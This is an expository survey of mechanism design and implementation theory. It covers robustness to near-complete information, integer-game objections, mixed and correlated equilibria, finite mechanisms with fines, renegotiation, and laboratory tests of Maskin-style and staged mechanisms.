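Aghion and colleagues prove a general theorem for all mechanisms with finitely many stages in which agents observe all earlier moves. If such a mechanism implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium, arbitrarily small perturbations can give it a bad sequential equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, each agent's plan is optimal at every point given the agent's beliefs, and beliefs after unexpected moves must be consistent with small mistakes by the players. The main proof assumes finitely many messages, but an extension covers mechanisms with integer games under further conditions. A preliminary paper by Kunimoto and Tercieux, *Implementation with Near-Complete Information* (2009), had reached a similar result for subgame perfection.

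The perturbation resembles Chung and Ely's. In state θ there is a small chance that one agent sees θ′ while the others see θ. Otherwise, all signals are correct. The agents play the equilibrium for θ in both states. If someone makes an unexpected move, an agent who has seen θ′ concludes that the state is θ. Threats that are credible in θ therefore remain credible in θ′, where they support the wrong outcome.

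These doubts are small at every level of belief, so everyone is nearly certain of the state, nearly certain that everyone else is nearly certain, and so on. The theorem also excludes the "crazy types" of earlier work on refinements, such as players who enjoy telling the truth. Under the theorem, at least one small perturbation creates a bad equilibrium, but others may not, and the good equilibrium may exist alongside the bad one.

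### Agents who know their own preferences

Both theorems depend on agents being unsure of their own preferences. Chung and Ely show that if each agent is sure of their own preferences and unsure only of other agents', any message that was dominated under complete information is still dominated.

Such certainty is realistic when people trade familiar goods, because they usually know what they like. It is less realistic in one of Chung and Ely's examples, where an employee's effort determines an employer's future profit, which affects the employer's attitude to risk. Only the employee knows the effort, so the employer may well suspect that the employee knows more about the employer's own position. In their setting, a contract that still works despite this doubt can't make definite payments depend on profit, which removes the reward for effort.

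Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, study staged games between two agents who are sure of their own preferences and get almost perfect signals about each other's. They show that if a function can be implemented by a two-stage game, in which one agent moves and then the other, its implementation survives this kind of noise, but that implementation by longer games often doesn't.

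In their example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage. Every worker likes the high wage best, but only workers with good outside options would refuse the low one. The firm wants to pay the high wage only to those workers, a rule that isn't monotonic. If workers know their own options and the firm is nearly sure of them, the result hardly changes. If instead the firm knows more about those options than the worker does, another equilibrium appears in which workers treat a low offer as evidence that their options are good and refuse it, so the firm always offers the high wage.

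In the three-stage trade game, honest reporting fails even if the buyer knows the value exactly, because the argument depends only on the seller's doubts. But the damage is small in that case. If the two values are equally likely and the seller's signal is wrong 1% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer who values the good at 14 lies about 4% of the time, and a seller who has seen "14" challenges a report of 10 about 81% of the time. As the seller's signal improves, the lies become rarer and the price is almost always right. The equilibrium in which the price is always 10 also disappears, because a seller who has seen "14" would challenge and a buyer who knew the good was worth 14 would accept the offer.

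### One equilibrium that survives errors in the model

A designer who trusts the agents to find the good equilibrium may still worry about having misjudged their beliefs. Oury and Tercieux (2009), in *Continuous Implementation*, require only that one equilibrium give the right outcome for the types in the designer's model and nearly the right outcome for all types close to them. They show that if the model has complete information, even this requirement can be met only under Maskin monotonicity.

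In general, Oury and Tercieux's condition leads back to full implementation. In the version published in 2012, they connect it closely to full implementation in rationalizable strategies, which requires every combination of rationalizable messages to yield the right outcome. A message is rationalizable if it survives when agents repeatedly discard messages that are not a best reply to any belief about the messages the others have left.

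The argument works by contagion. Any rationalizable message is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do, and some types very close to the designer's model hold nearly that belief and strictly prefer that message. These types must send it in every equilibrium, including the one the designer is counting on, so it must lead to the desired outcome. Oury and Tercieux break ties by assuming that sending a message may slightly lower the sender's payoff.

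The converse also holds for finite mechanisms. *Continuous Implementation* relies on a lemma by Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris, restated in Oury and Tercieux (2012), *Supplement to "Continuous Implementation"*. By this lemma, types close enough to those in the model have no additional rationalizable messages. So if all the rationalizable messages of the types in the model give the right outcome, any equilibrium gives the right outcome at nearby types too.

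Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2022), in *Continuous implementation with direct revelation mechanisms*, describe an example from Oury and Tercieux's working paper. Two agents almost always agree on which of them values an object at 50, while the other values it at 30. The designer wants to give it free to the one who values it more. If each can say only "mine" or "yours", and conflicting claims cost them 40 each, then agent 2 getting the object is a strict equilibrium even when agent 1 values it more. Adding a third message, "mine+", changes this. The table gives the payoffs to agents 1 and 2 when agent 1 has the higher value:

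| Agent 1 says | Agent 2: "mine" | Agent 2: "yours" | Agent 2: "mine+" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mine" | −40, −40 | 50, 0 | −40, −5 |
| "yours" | 0, 30 | −40, −40 | −35, 0 |
| "mine+" | 15, −40 | 0, −35 | −30, −50 |

Agent 1 always does better with "mine+" than with "yours". Once agent 1 has discarded "yours", agent 2 does best by saying "yours", and agent 1 then does best by saying "mine", which leaves only the right outcome. Nobody sends "mine+", but the direct mechanism fails because it lacks that message.

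These conclusions depend on which types count as close. Oury and Tercieux require only that beliefs be similar at the lower levels. Alice may be nearly sure of the state, nearly sure that Bob is, and so on for a hundred levels, but believe something quite different at the next. Chen and colleagues show that if beliefs must be similar at all levels, a direct mechanism needs little more than a strict truthful equilibrium, a much weaker condition. It also matters whether agents know their own payoffs. Chen, Kunimoto and Sun (2023), in *Continuous implementation with payoff knowledge*, contrast their results for agents who do with the substantial restriction that Oury and Tercieux found for agents who don't.

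### When the designer doesn't know what agents believe

The designer's model may contain large errors. In *Robust Implementation*, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris (2003) consider a designer who has no information about what agents believe about each other's types. They use ex post equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies whatever types the others have. They find that a condition called ex post monotonicity is necessary for full implementation, and also sufficient in economic settings. It is the counterpart of Jackson's condition, but uses comparisons for each combination of types instead of averages.

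The firm's bet shows why this is harder to satisfy. Honest workers refused it only because they thought there was a good chance their colleague was a beginner. A worker who was sure of having an expert colleague would expect 4 from honesty and 5 from the bet, and would take it. For honest workers to refuse the bet whatever they believe, it can't pay more than 4 when the colleague reports "expert". But workers already get 4 each when both always say "expert", so no such bet gives them a reason to stop lying.

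## Objections to the mechanisms and the repairs, 1992 to 2025

If agents have even slight doubts about the state, a designer can again implement only monotonic rules. But the proof that monotonic rules are implementable also has a weakness, because it uses an integer game to settle all serious disagreements. Matthew Jackson's criticism of such devices in 1992 led researchers to look for mechanisms that work without them. Other critics doubted that agents would carry out the mechanisms' punishments, or that the theory helps anyone design a real institution.

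### Games that have no equilibrium

When agents want different outcomes, the integer game has no equilibrium, and Maskin's proof uses this to show that disagreement can't produce a bad equilibrium. Jackson objected that this doesn't rule out a bad outcome. People playing the game would still have to name numbers, and one of them would win, though the theory doesn't predict who.

The difficulty is worse if agents choose at random. Suppose Bob might name any whole number, each with positive probability. Whatever number Alice names, she could reduce the risk that Bob's is higher by naming a larger one. She therefore has no best reply, so no equilibrium can include this situation, however plausible the behaviour may be.

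Suppose a designer assumes only that agents avoid weakly dominated messages, and wants every combination of the remaining messages to give an acceptable outcome. Jackson showed that almost any rule can be implemented in this sense if the mechanism may contain infinite chains of dominated messages. Without such chains, that is, with a bounded mechanism, a single-valued rule can be implemented only if it is strategy-proof. Rules that accept several outcomes are less restricted. *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms* (Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues, 2019) shows that bounded mechanisms can implement the Pareto rule, which settles a question Tilman Börgers raised in 1991.

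Every finite mechanism is bounded, because a chain of messages, each dominated by the next, must end when the messages run out. John Nash proved that a finite mechanism also has an equilibrium in every state if agents may use mixed strategies, which means choosing among messages at random with fixed probabilities. The designer therefore can't remove bad equilibria by leaving a state with no equilibrium.

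### When agents choose at random

The modulo game is finite, so it must have mixed equilibria. In the earlier example with three agents, the rule picks a in state s, where agents 1, 2 and 3 rank a, c and b first. Suppose agent 1 reports state t with outcome a, agent 2 reports state s with outcome c, and agent 3 reports state s with outcome b. The rule picks none of these outcomes in the state reported with it, so no agent can create an agreement or a single dissent by changing their own message, and the modulo game determines the outcome.

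If each agent names 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the total divided by 3 is equally likely to leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, whatever any one agent does. Each agent wins a third of the time and can't do better, so the agents are in equilibrium. The three outcomes are equally likely, although the designer wants outcome *a* for certain.

Unlimited numbers prevent this equilibrium, but Maskin and Sjostrom explain that the canonical mechanism has another problem with mixed strategies. Each agent proposes only one outcome, which is used both if the agent is the sole dissenter and if the agent wins the integer game. Suppose that half the time the others agree on an outcome worth 0 to Alice. By dissenting she could obtain b, worth 8 to her, but not her favourite, c, worth 10. The other half of the time, the others disagree and she can win the integer game. Proposing b gives her 8 in both cases,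 while proposing c gives her 0 or 10, an average of 5. She therefore proposes b and doesn't get her favourite outcome when she wins the integer game, although the proof requires that the winner does.

Maskin's 1999 article includes a version that fixes this by letting each agent submit a separate proposal for every agreement they might challenge. Alice can then ask for b as a dissenter and for c in the integer game. With this change Maskin's theorem also covers mixed equilibria, but the mechanism still needs integers with no upper limit.

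Jackson gave an example of a monotonic function for which no finite mechanism would do. Two agents rank four outcomes as follows:

| Rank | Agent 1, both states | Agent 2, state 1 | Agent 2, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | a | a | b |
| 2nd | b | b | a |
| 3rd | c and d, tied | d | c and d, tied |
| 4th | | c | |

The function picks a in state 1 and c in state 2. It is monotonic because a falls below b for agent 2 when the state changes from 1 to 2, and c falls below d when it changes back. If we ignore mixed strategies, this mechanism implements it:

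| | Agent 2: Left | Agent 2: Middle | Agent 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Top** | a | b | c |
| **Agent 1: Centre** | b | a | c |
| **Agent 1: Bottom** | d | d | c |

In state 1, the only pure (non-random) equilibria are the two that give a. In state 2, agent 1 wants a and agent 2 wants b, so in the four cells that contain a and b, one agent always wants to switch. The only pure equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives c. But there is also an equilibrium in which agent 1 mixes evenly between Top and Centre and agent 2 between Left and Middle. The outcome is then a or b, and both agents prefer either to c, so they have little reason to play the equilibrium the designer is relying on.

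Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, summarise Jackson's proof that every finite mechanism for this function has the same flaw:

1. Remove every message that leads to c or d whatever the other agent sends. Some messages remain, because the mechanism must be able to give a in state 1. Each of them gives a or b in combination with some remaining message of the other agent.
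2. The reduced game is finite, so it has an equilibrium in state 2, possibly a mixed one. This equilibrium gives a or b with positive probability. Otherwise agent 2 could gain by switching to a message that gives a or b against something agent 1 might send.
3. Restore the removed messages. They lead only to c or d, which both agents rank last in state 2, so neither agent wants to use them. The equilibrium survives, and at least some of the time it gives the wrong outcome.

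The function is strange, since in state 2 it picks an outcome that both agents dislike. But the example shows that finite mechanisms can't implement every monotonic rule unless the designer knows more about preferences or has other instruments, such as money.

### Putting mixed equilibria to use

Mezzetti and Renou (2010), in *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, argue that mixed equilibria matter even if people rarely toss coins to make decisions, because a mixed strategy can also describe others' uncertainty about what an agent will do. They cite Harsanyi's 1973 result that almost every mixed equilibrium approximates a pure equilibrium of a similar game in which the players are slightly unsure of one another's preferences. Since complete information is an approximation, a designer who ignores mixed equilibria may be ignoring pure equilibria of the game the agents are actually playing.

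Mezzetti and Renou also make use of mixed equilibria. Maskin's definition requires a pure equilibrium for every acceptable outcome. Theirs requires only that each acceptable outcome occur with positive probability in some equilibrium, and that no equilibrium ever give an unacceptable one. In their example, a rule accepts only a in state 1 and all four outcomes in state 2:

| Rank | Agent 1, state 1 | Agent 2, state 1 | Agent 1, state 2 | Agent 2, state 2 |
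|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | b | c | a | c |
| 2nd | a | a | d | d |
| 3rd | c | b | c | a |
| 4th | d | d | b | b |

This rule isn't monotonic. Both agents rank b last in state 2 and higher in state 1, so a monotonic rule that accepts b in state 2 must accept it in state 1 as well. But a mechanism with two messages for each agent is enough under the new definition:

| | Agent 2: Left | Agent 2: Right |
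|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Top** | a | b |
| **Agent 1: Bottom** | d | c |

In state 1, Top is better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 then prefers Left, so the only equilibrium gives a. In state 2, the mechanism has pure equilibria that give a and c, and a mixed equilibrium in which all four outcomes can occur. In the mixed equilibrium, b results from random message choices that could have produced d instead. Agent 1 likes d much less in state 1 than in state 2, so the same mixture is not an equilibrium in state 1.

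In the version published under the same title, Mezzetti and Renou (2012) show that a condition called set-monotonicity is necessary for this kind of implementation, and sufficient with at least three agents and no veto power. (Set-monotonicity in the literature on strategy-proof voting is a different condition.) When rankings are strict, a set-monotonic rule must keep all the outcomes it accepts unless at least one of them has fallen in someone's ranking, in which case it may drop any of them.

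Set-monotonicity admits some voting rules that Maskin monotonicity excludes, such as the top cycle. This rule selects the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group in a majority vote, so a Condorcet winner is always the only one selected. In the earlier example with a majority cycle, the rule selects a, b and c, but after a voter moves c above b, it selects only c. Maskin monotonicity forbids dropping a, because a hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking, but set-monotonicity allows it because b, which was also a winner, has fallen.

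When rankings are strict, the two conditions are identical for single-valued rules, so the weaker condition does not admit any more of them. The general proof of sufficiency still uses an integer game, so this work weakens the condition on rules but does not answer Jackson's objection.

### A finite mechanism with lotteries and fines

Chen and colleagues answer Jackson for settings with money. In their model, the designer can use lotteries and payments, and each agent's payoff is the expected value of the decision plus or minus any payment. With finitely many states and at least two agents, a finite mechanism can implement a social choice function, mixed equilibria included, if and only if the function is Maskin monotonic. The theorem doesn't require the no-veto-power condition. Truth-telling is an equilibrium, every equilibrium gives exactly the right outcome, and nobody pays anything in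 equilibrium.

In the original energy example, the authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice's favourite fuel is gas in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Under the mechanism, she and Bob each make a personal report about their own preferences and a state report about both people's preferences. The authority picks one of them at random and provisionally accepts that person's state report, which the other person's personal report may contradict. The mechanism then uses three devices to ensure that Alice and Bob report truthfully.

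- **Challenges.** Suppose the authority has picked Bob, whose state report is "state 1", so the provisional outcome is oil. If Alice's personal report gives her preferences in state 2, this counts as a challenge, and nuclear power replaces oil. She ranks nuclear power last in state 1 and first in state 2, so she gains from the challenge only if Bob's report is false. The authority fixes the replacement for every possible personal report in advance, in such a way that a true report is never worse for Alice than a false one.
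- **Dictator lotteries.** If the state reports differ or someone makes a challenge, there is a small probability that the authority lets a single agent's personal report determine the outcome. Alice would get gas if she had reported her state 1 preferences and nuclear power if she had reported her state 2 preferences, so a lie would hurt her. Both agents also pay a penalty, which makes this worse for them than any ordinary outcome. If a state report combines preferences that can't occur together, the authority uses these lotteries for certain.
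- **Cross-checking.** Both state reports describe Alice's preferences, and so does her personal report. If the two state reports agree about her, nobody pays. If they differ, Alice pays a large fine, while Bob receives the same amount if his description matches her personal report and pays it if not. The same rules apply to the reports about Bob.

Suppose the true state is 2, but all reports say state 1 and the outcome is oil. Alice can gain by giving a true personal report, because this challenges Bob's state report and may get her nuclear power. But once she does, the dictator lotteries have a chance of being used, so Bob also does better with a true personal report. When both personal reports are true, the fines lead both to report the state truthfully too, so the only stable result is gas.

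The general proof applies the same reasoning to every message that an agent might send in equilibrium:

1. If an agent sometimes lies in a personal report, there must be no chance of a dictator lottery when they do so. The lie could never help in a challenge and would hurt in a lottery, and an agent's personal report doesn't affect their own fines. The state reports must therefore agree, and nobody can be making a challenge.
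2. If an agent's personal report is always true, the others must describe that agent truthfully in their state reports, because doing so saves them at least the fine. The agent must then describe themselves in the same way.
3. All agents therefore report the same state. If every personal report is true, step 2 makes the state reports true. If someone sometimes lies, step 1 requires the state reports to agree, and a further short argument extends this to the liar's other messages.
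4. Nobody challenges the agreed state. A challenge would create a chance of dictator lotteries, which would make all personal reports true and therefore all state reports too. But an agent who tells the truth never challenges a true report.
5. If the agreed state led to the wrong outcome, monotonicity would guarantee that some agent had a preference reversal and could gain by making a challenge. Since nobody does, the outcome is right.

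This mechanism replaces the numbers in Maskin's mechanism with agents' personal reports. Any disagreement gives agents a reason to tell the truth, whereas an integer game leaves disagreeing agents without an equilibrium. Because the new mechanism is finite and uses Nash equilibrium without refinements, it still works when agents have slight doubts about the state.

### What the money does

The fines may need to be large. Suppose Alice and Bob each value their first choice of fuel at $30, their second at $20, their third at $10 and their last at nothing. A penalty of $40 makes the dictator lotteries worse than any ordinary outcome. But the cross-checking fine must then exceed $70, the difference between getting the first choice without the penalty and the last choice with it. Nobody pays this fine in equilibrium, but both agents must be able to pay it, and it is more than twice the $30 each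 has at stake in the decision.

Chen and colleagues show that arbitrarily small fines are enough if there are at least three agents and the function remains monotonic when challenges can lead only to lotteries without payments. They use Abreu and Matsushima's method of splitting the decision into many small parts. The result also holds with two agents if some outcome is always worst for both. Jackson's example has such an outcome, c, so small fines can implement even that function, provided the agents value money additively.

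Payments also make monotonicity easier to satisfy. In the altered energy example, no mechanism can implement the authority's rule without them, because the only change between the states is that nuclear power moves from last place to third in Alice's ranking, still below oil. With the dollar values above, nuclear power plus $15 is worth $15 to Alice in state 1 and $25 in state 2, while oil is worth $20 in both. She therefore prefers oil in state 1 but nuclear power plus $15 in state 2, so the rule is monotonic once payments are allowed.

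This depends on how much she values each fuel, not only on how she ranks them. If nuclear power had risen to third place only because coal had become worth less to her, oil would not have fallen relative to anything, and the rule would still fail.

The theorem therefore shows what a designer can do when people value money additively, can afford the fines and care only about the expected value of a lottery. It doesn't show that finite mechanisms are enough for elections, where paying voters is usually unacceptable. It also demands a lot of the agents, since each must know and report everyone's preferences.

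### Agents who learn from regret

Equilibrium reasoning also demands a lot of agents. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, look for a mechanism that works when agents only learn from experience. In regret matching, a procedure that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell analysed in 2000, players shift towards choices that would have served them better in past rounds. If they all do this, the pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

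A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of messages. If a mediator drew a combination from it and told each agent only their own message, nobody would gain by sending a different one. Drivers who obey a traffic light are in such an equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but the reverse isn't true, so a designer has more equilibria to consider.

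Monotonicity is still sufficient. Banerjee and colleagues build a finite mechanism with lotteries and fines in which every correlated equilibrium gives the right outcome and no payments are made in equilibrium. Agents report the state twice and pay a large fine if someone else successfully challenges their report. This deters every harmful lie except those that only the liar would want to challenge. To deter those too, the mechanism gives the other agents a small incentive to describe the liar truthfully, and fines the liar if their descriptions amount to a challenge.

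In simulations of trade between a buyer and a seller, agents who used regret matching reached the desired outcomes without knowing each other's preferences. But this learning takes many rounds with the same preferences. It could work for firms that trade every day, but it is unlikely to help a couple who divide their property once.

### When someone makes a mistake

Full implementation restricts only the equilibrium outcomes, so a single agent's mistake can lead to an unacceptable outcome. In *Safe implementation*, Gavan and Penta (2025) add to the social choice rule a list of the outcomes that are at least acceptable in each state. A mechanism is safe if the outcome remains acceptable when up to k agents deviate from an equilibrium.

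In their example, three firms each have a monopoly in a different country. A competition authority can keep the monopolies (a), open the markets (b), or let the indebted third firm go bankrupt and divide its market between the others (c). Demand in the third market is low, medium or high. The authority wants a when demand is low and b otherwise, and it regards c as unacceptable unless demand is high.

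When demand is high, all three firms prefer a to b, so they could behave as if demand were low and keep their monopolies unless one of them could gain by deviating. A firm would gain only if deviating led to c. But if a firm can bring about c by deviating from the low-demand equilibrium, it can also do so by mistake when demand really is low, and c is unacceptable then. The authority can implement its rule, but not safely. To implement a rule safely, it has to accept a when demand is high as well.

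For single-valued rules, the necessary condition is a stricter form of monotonicity that Gavan and Penta call comonotonicity. An outcome must stay chosen unless it falls relative to an outcome that was acceptable in the original state, and the set of acceptable outcomes must satisfy a similar condition. Some economic settings allow this, but with sufficiently varied preferences, plausible safety requirements cannot be met under any solution concept. *Safe implementation in mixed Nash equilibrium* (Chopra, Gavan and Penta, 2026) extends the analysis to mixed equilibria, which again weakens the necessary condition.

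### Bargaining away the punishments

Many mechanisms deter lies by threatening outcomes that are bad for everyone. If the agents wrote the rules themselves, as partners to a contract do, they can tear them up when such an outcome arises and agree on a better one. Maskin and John Moore analysed this problem in an article of 1999. Maskin and Sjostrom present its main example:

| State | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | The rule picks |
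|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b | c, a, b | a |
| 2 | a, c, b | b, a, c | b |

Without renegotiation, the designer can let agent 2 choose between a and b. But in state 1, both agents rank b below both a and c, so if agent 2 chose b, they would renegotiate. This does no harm if they would settle on a, but if they would settle on c, agent 2's favourite, agent 2 will choose b to start the negotiation.

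In that case no other mechanism works either. Suppose agent 1 behaves as in state 1 and agent 2 behaves as in state 2. If the state is really 1, the result must be no better for agent 2 than a, or agent 2 would pretend that the state was 2. The mechanism can't prescribe b, because the agents would renegotiate it to c, which agent 2 prefers to a, so it must prescribe a. But then if the state is really 2, agent 1 can get a instead of b by pretending that it is 1. Agent 1 won't agree to renegotiate, because a is agent 1's favourite outcome.

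Implementation is hardest with two agents. The designer can't tell which of them deviated and so needs to punish both, but they will renegotiate any outcome that is worse for both than some alternative. When both value money additively, renegotiation leaves them dividing a fixed total, so one agent's loss is the other's gain. All equilibria then give the same payoffs, and refinements such as subgame perfection can't help.

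If the parties are risk-averse, a mechanism can punish both of them with a lottery. Suppose two partners have $100 to divide, and each values an amount of money at its square root. An even split is worth about 7.1 to each of them, while a coin toss for the whole sum is worth only 5 on average. After the toss, the winner has no reason to share, so renegotiation can't undo the punishment. But the toss deters them only if they also can't renegotiate before the coin lands, as Maskin and Moore assume.

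A third participant makes the problem much easier, because the other two can both lose resources to that person. Sjöström showed in 1999 that when three or more agents divide goods, a mechanism can implement any ordinal, Pareto-optimal social choice function that never leaves anyone with nothing, even if the agents can renegotiate. The result relies on undominated Nash equilibrium and mild assumptions about how the agents bargain. The third person might collude with one of the others, but Sjöström's equilibria withstand this as long as the colluders can't sign binding side agreements.

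A government that runs a mechanism itself may also fail to carry out its threats. In some versions of the canonical mechanism for dividing goods, everyone except the winner of the final contest gets nothing. A government that cares about its citizens would not want to impose that outcome, and citizens who realise this have less reason to fear it.

### Are the mechanisms meant for use?

Sönmez, who helped redesign school admissions and kidney exchange, values basic research such as Maskin's theorem but says it doesn't directly address practical problems. He objects to the complexity of the mechanism, and he also finds it abstract to rely on equilibrium under strong assumptions about rationality. In his approach, a designer identifies what an existing institution is supposed to achieve, finds out why it fails, and changes only the parts responsible.

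Sönmez contrasts Maskin's work with the redesign of the system that assigns new American doctors to hospitals. Alvin Roth took on the redesign in 1995, during a crisis of confidence in the system. A stable assignment might not exist because some couples wanted jobs near each other, and no algorithm could guarantee that honesty was always best. Roth and Elliott Peranson, who ran the system's software, tested a new algorithm on several years of real data. It found a stable assignment every time, and further experiments suggested that almost no doctor could gain by misreporting. The system adopted the algorithm for the 1998 match, although no one yet had a theory of why it worked so well.

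Maskin and Sjostrom reply, as Serrano does, that applications call for much simpler mechanisms. The general construction proves that a rule can be implemented, so the search for a simpler mechanism isn't hopeless from the start. The reply is strongest for the theory's impossibility results, which apply to every mechanism and so don't depend on integer games.

The theory is less convincing as a guide to which mechanism to adopt. The Boston school admissions mechanism implements the stable matchings without an integer game, but only if families can predict one another's rankings. Boston replaced it in 2005 with a system in which no family can gain by ranking schools dishonestly, and England banned the Boston mechanism in 2007.

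## Laboratory tests, 1996 to 2023

In a laboratory, an experimenter can create the situation that full implementation theory describes by setting what each outcome is worth to each subject and telling everyone the state. The experimenter then checks whether the mechanism gives the outcome the designer wants. Economists have tested Maskin's mechanism, the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism and staged games this way. None worked as reliably as the theory predicts, for reasons that differ by mechanism.

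### Maskin's mechanism with three agents

Cabrales, Charness and Corchón (1998), in *An Experiment on Nash Implementation*, tested Maskin's mechanism on students in Barcelona. Groups of three faced the following rankings, listed from best to worst:

| State | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | The rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, a, b | a |
| yellow | b, c, a | c, a, b | a, b, c | c |
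| green | c, a, b | a, b, c | b, c, a | b |

In every state, the rule gives one agent their best outcome, another their second-best and a third their worst. Agents earned 1,500 pesetas for their best outcome, 1,000 for their second-best and 500 for their worst, when 500 pesetas were worth about $3.

The experimenter drew a coloured card in front of everyone. Each subject wrote down a colour, an outcome and a number from 1 to 3. If at least two colours matched, the designer usually acted on that colour, but for each colour one agent could overturn a false report. For example, if agents 2 and 3 said "red", agent 1 could get b by saying "yellow" or c by saying "green". Agent 1 likes a best when the state is red, so overturning the report helps agent 1 only if the others are lying. If all three colours differed, a modulo game determined whose outcome to use. Cabrales and colleagues saw no way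 to run a true integer game, because a session has to end and the subject who writes zeros fastest might win.

There were four sessions, each with 15 students and ten rounds, and the groups changed every round. In two of the sessions, anyone who dissented alone without being the agent entitled to overturn the report paid a fine of 100 or 200 pesetas. Each version produced 100 group decisions:

| | Without the fine | With the fine |
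|---|---|---|
| Decisions that gave the designer's outcome | 68% | 80% |
| Truthful reports by agents who get their best outcome if all are honest | 93% | 90% |
| Truthful reports by agents who get their second-best outcome | 54% | 66% |
| Truthful reports by agents who get their worst outcome | 23% | 45% |
| Decisions that went to the modulo game | 18% | 7% |

Picking outcomes at random would have succeeded a third of the time, so the mechanism did much better than chance. But the experiment didn't compare it with a simple majority vote on the colour, so it can't show how much the dissent clause contributed. The difference between the two versions is also less certain than 100 decisions per version would suggest, because only 30 people took part in each.

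The failures seem to have come mainly from a weak incentive to tell the truth. Suppose the state is red and agent 1 says so, as agent 1 almost always did. If agent 3 is honest too, the outcome is a whatever agent 2 says, so agent 2 loses nothing by lying. If agent 3 lies, agent 2 can gain by lying as well. For instance, when both say "yellow", they get c, which both prefer to a. Both therefore have a reason to try lying, even though the joint lie isn't an equilibrium, since agent 2 could do better still by starting the modulo game and winning it with b. The fine made a lone lie costly, and the least favoured agents then told the truth nearly twice as often.

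Cabrales and colleagues also see support for Jackson's warning about mixed equilibria, since some of these equilibria roughly match what the subjects did. But the match requires odd beliefs. In the red state, agent 3 would have to be certain that agent 2 never says "yellow", although agent 2 often did.

Their other explanation is caution. Agent 3 gets 1,000 pesetas for certain by telling the truth in the red state, while a lie may lead to the modulo game and a payment of only 500. But if agent 2 says "yellow" and "green" equally often, caution justifies honesty only for someone who values a rise from 1,000 to 1,500 pesetas less than a quarter as much as a rise from 500 to 1,000. Few people are that cautious about $3, so many of the honest reports probably came from a preference for honesty.

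Some subjects were confused. Naming their own favourite outcome could never hurt them, yet only 34 of the 60 did so in every round. On average, the subjects did so 84% of the time.

### How far people reason

The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism splits a decision into many small stages and fines whoever lies earliest. In theory it works only if there are enough stages to make each one worth less than the fine. In 1996, Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavaş tested versions with 4, 8 and 12 stages. Only the versions with 8 and 12 stages met this condition, but Aghion and colleagues report that the version with 4 performed best.

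This is what one would expect from Glazer and Rosenthal's objection. Adding stages makes each lie less profitable, but it also lengthens the reasoning needed to rule out every lie. Someone who follows the argument for only two steps will correct half of a four-part decision but only a sixth of a twelve-part one.

In 2002 Elena Katok, Sefton and Yavaş compared a version of the mechanism in which everyone reports at once with one in which subjects move in turn. They concluded that people carry out only a few rounds of eliminating dominated messages and a few steps of backward induction. If people stop that early, the mechanism may not work as intended, even if the full chain of reasoning is consistent, as Abreu and Matsushima argued.

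### Buyers who expect punishment for honesty

Because of these results, Aghion and colleagues chose a staged mechanism that requires only two steps of backward induction. In their main experiment, 348 students at the University of Melbourne acted as buyers and sellers of a good worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. The designer wanted them to trade at half that value.

The rules resemble those of the earlier trade game, with different payments. If the seller accepts the buyer's report, they trade at a price of 35 or 10. If the seller challenges the report, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and may then buy the good for 5 more than the reported value. If the buyer does so, the seller receives the fine as well as the price. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 25 and nobody gets the good.

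When the good is worth 70, an honest buyer earns 35 if the seller accepts the report and loses 25 if the seller challenges it. A buyer who falsely reports 20 earns 60 if the seller accepts and 20 if the seller challenges, so lying guarantees at least 20.

When everyone knew the good's value, the later stages of the game worked almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of the lies and fewer than 5% of the honest reports. Buyers accepted more than 90% of the offers that followed a lie and refused nearly all of those that followed an honest report. But when the good was worth 70, buyers reported a value of 20 in 30.8% of cases.

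To find out why, Aghion and colleagues ran sessions with 90 more people and paid buyers for accurately predicting how often sellers would challenge. The table compares the average prediction with how often sellers actually challenged when the good was worth 70. The last two columns show what a buyer would earn on average at these rates by responding to a challenge in the most profitable way.

| | Challenges after the truth | Challenges after a lie | Earnings from the truth | Earnings from a lie |
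|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sellers did | 9.1% | 85.0% | 29.5 | 26.0 |
| What buyers predicted | 30.4% | 58.7% | 16.8 | 36.5 |

Buyers earned slightly more by telling the truth, but most believed they would earn more by lying. Even among the cases where buyers told the truth, their predictions implied in 72.7% that lying would have earned them more. Much of the honesty therefore seems to have come from the buyers' scruples rather than the mechanism's incentives. The exact share is uncertain. Because the true challenge rates were close to 0% and 100%, errors in measuring the predictions would tend to make buyers look more pessimistic about honesty and more optimistic about lying than they were.

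These beliefs can last because a buyer who always lies never finds out how sellers treat honest reports. About a quarter of the buyers in these sessions lied in each of the last ten rounds, and they told nearly two thirds of all the lies.

Another treatment tested whether the fear of unjustified challenges caused the lies. Sellers could no longer challenge a report of 70, so a buyer whose good was worth 70 could report honestly without risking a challenge. Among subjects who had already played ten rounds with less precise information, the share of lies fell to 7.1%, which is good evidence that the fear contributed to the lying. But this remedy works only when just one side's preferences depend on the state, or when both sides' preferences always change together. If both sides have private reasons to misreport, each must be open to challenge.

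### Adding a little noise

In half the rounds of the main experiment, buyers and sellers didn't know the value for certain. Each saw a ball drawn from a container, and its colour indicated the right value 95% or 90% of the time.

| | Exact information | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who saw "70" but reported 20 | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers who saw "70" and challenged a report of 20 | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
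| Sellers who saw "20" and challenged a report of 20 | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |

In separate sessions with only 1% noise, buyers lied about as often as they did with 5%.

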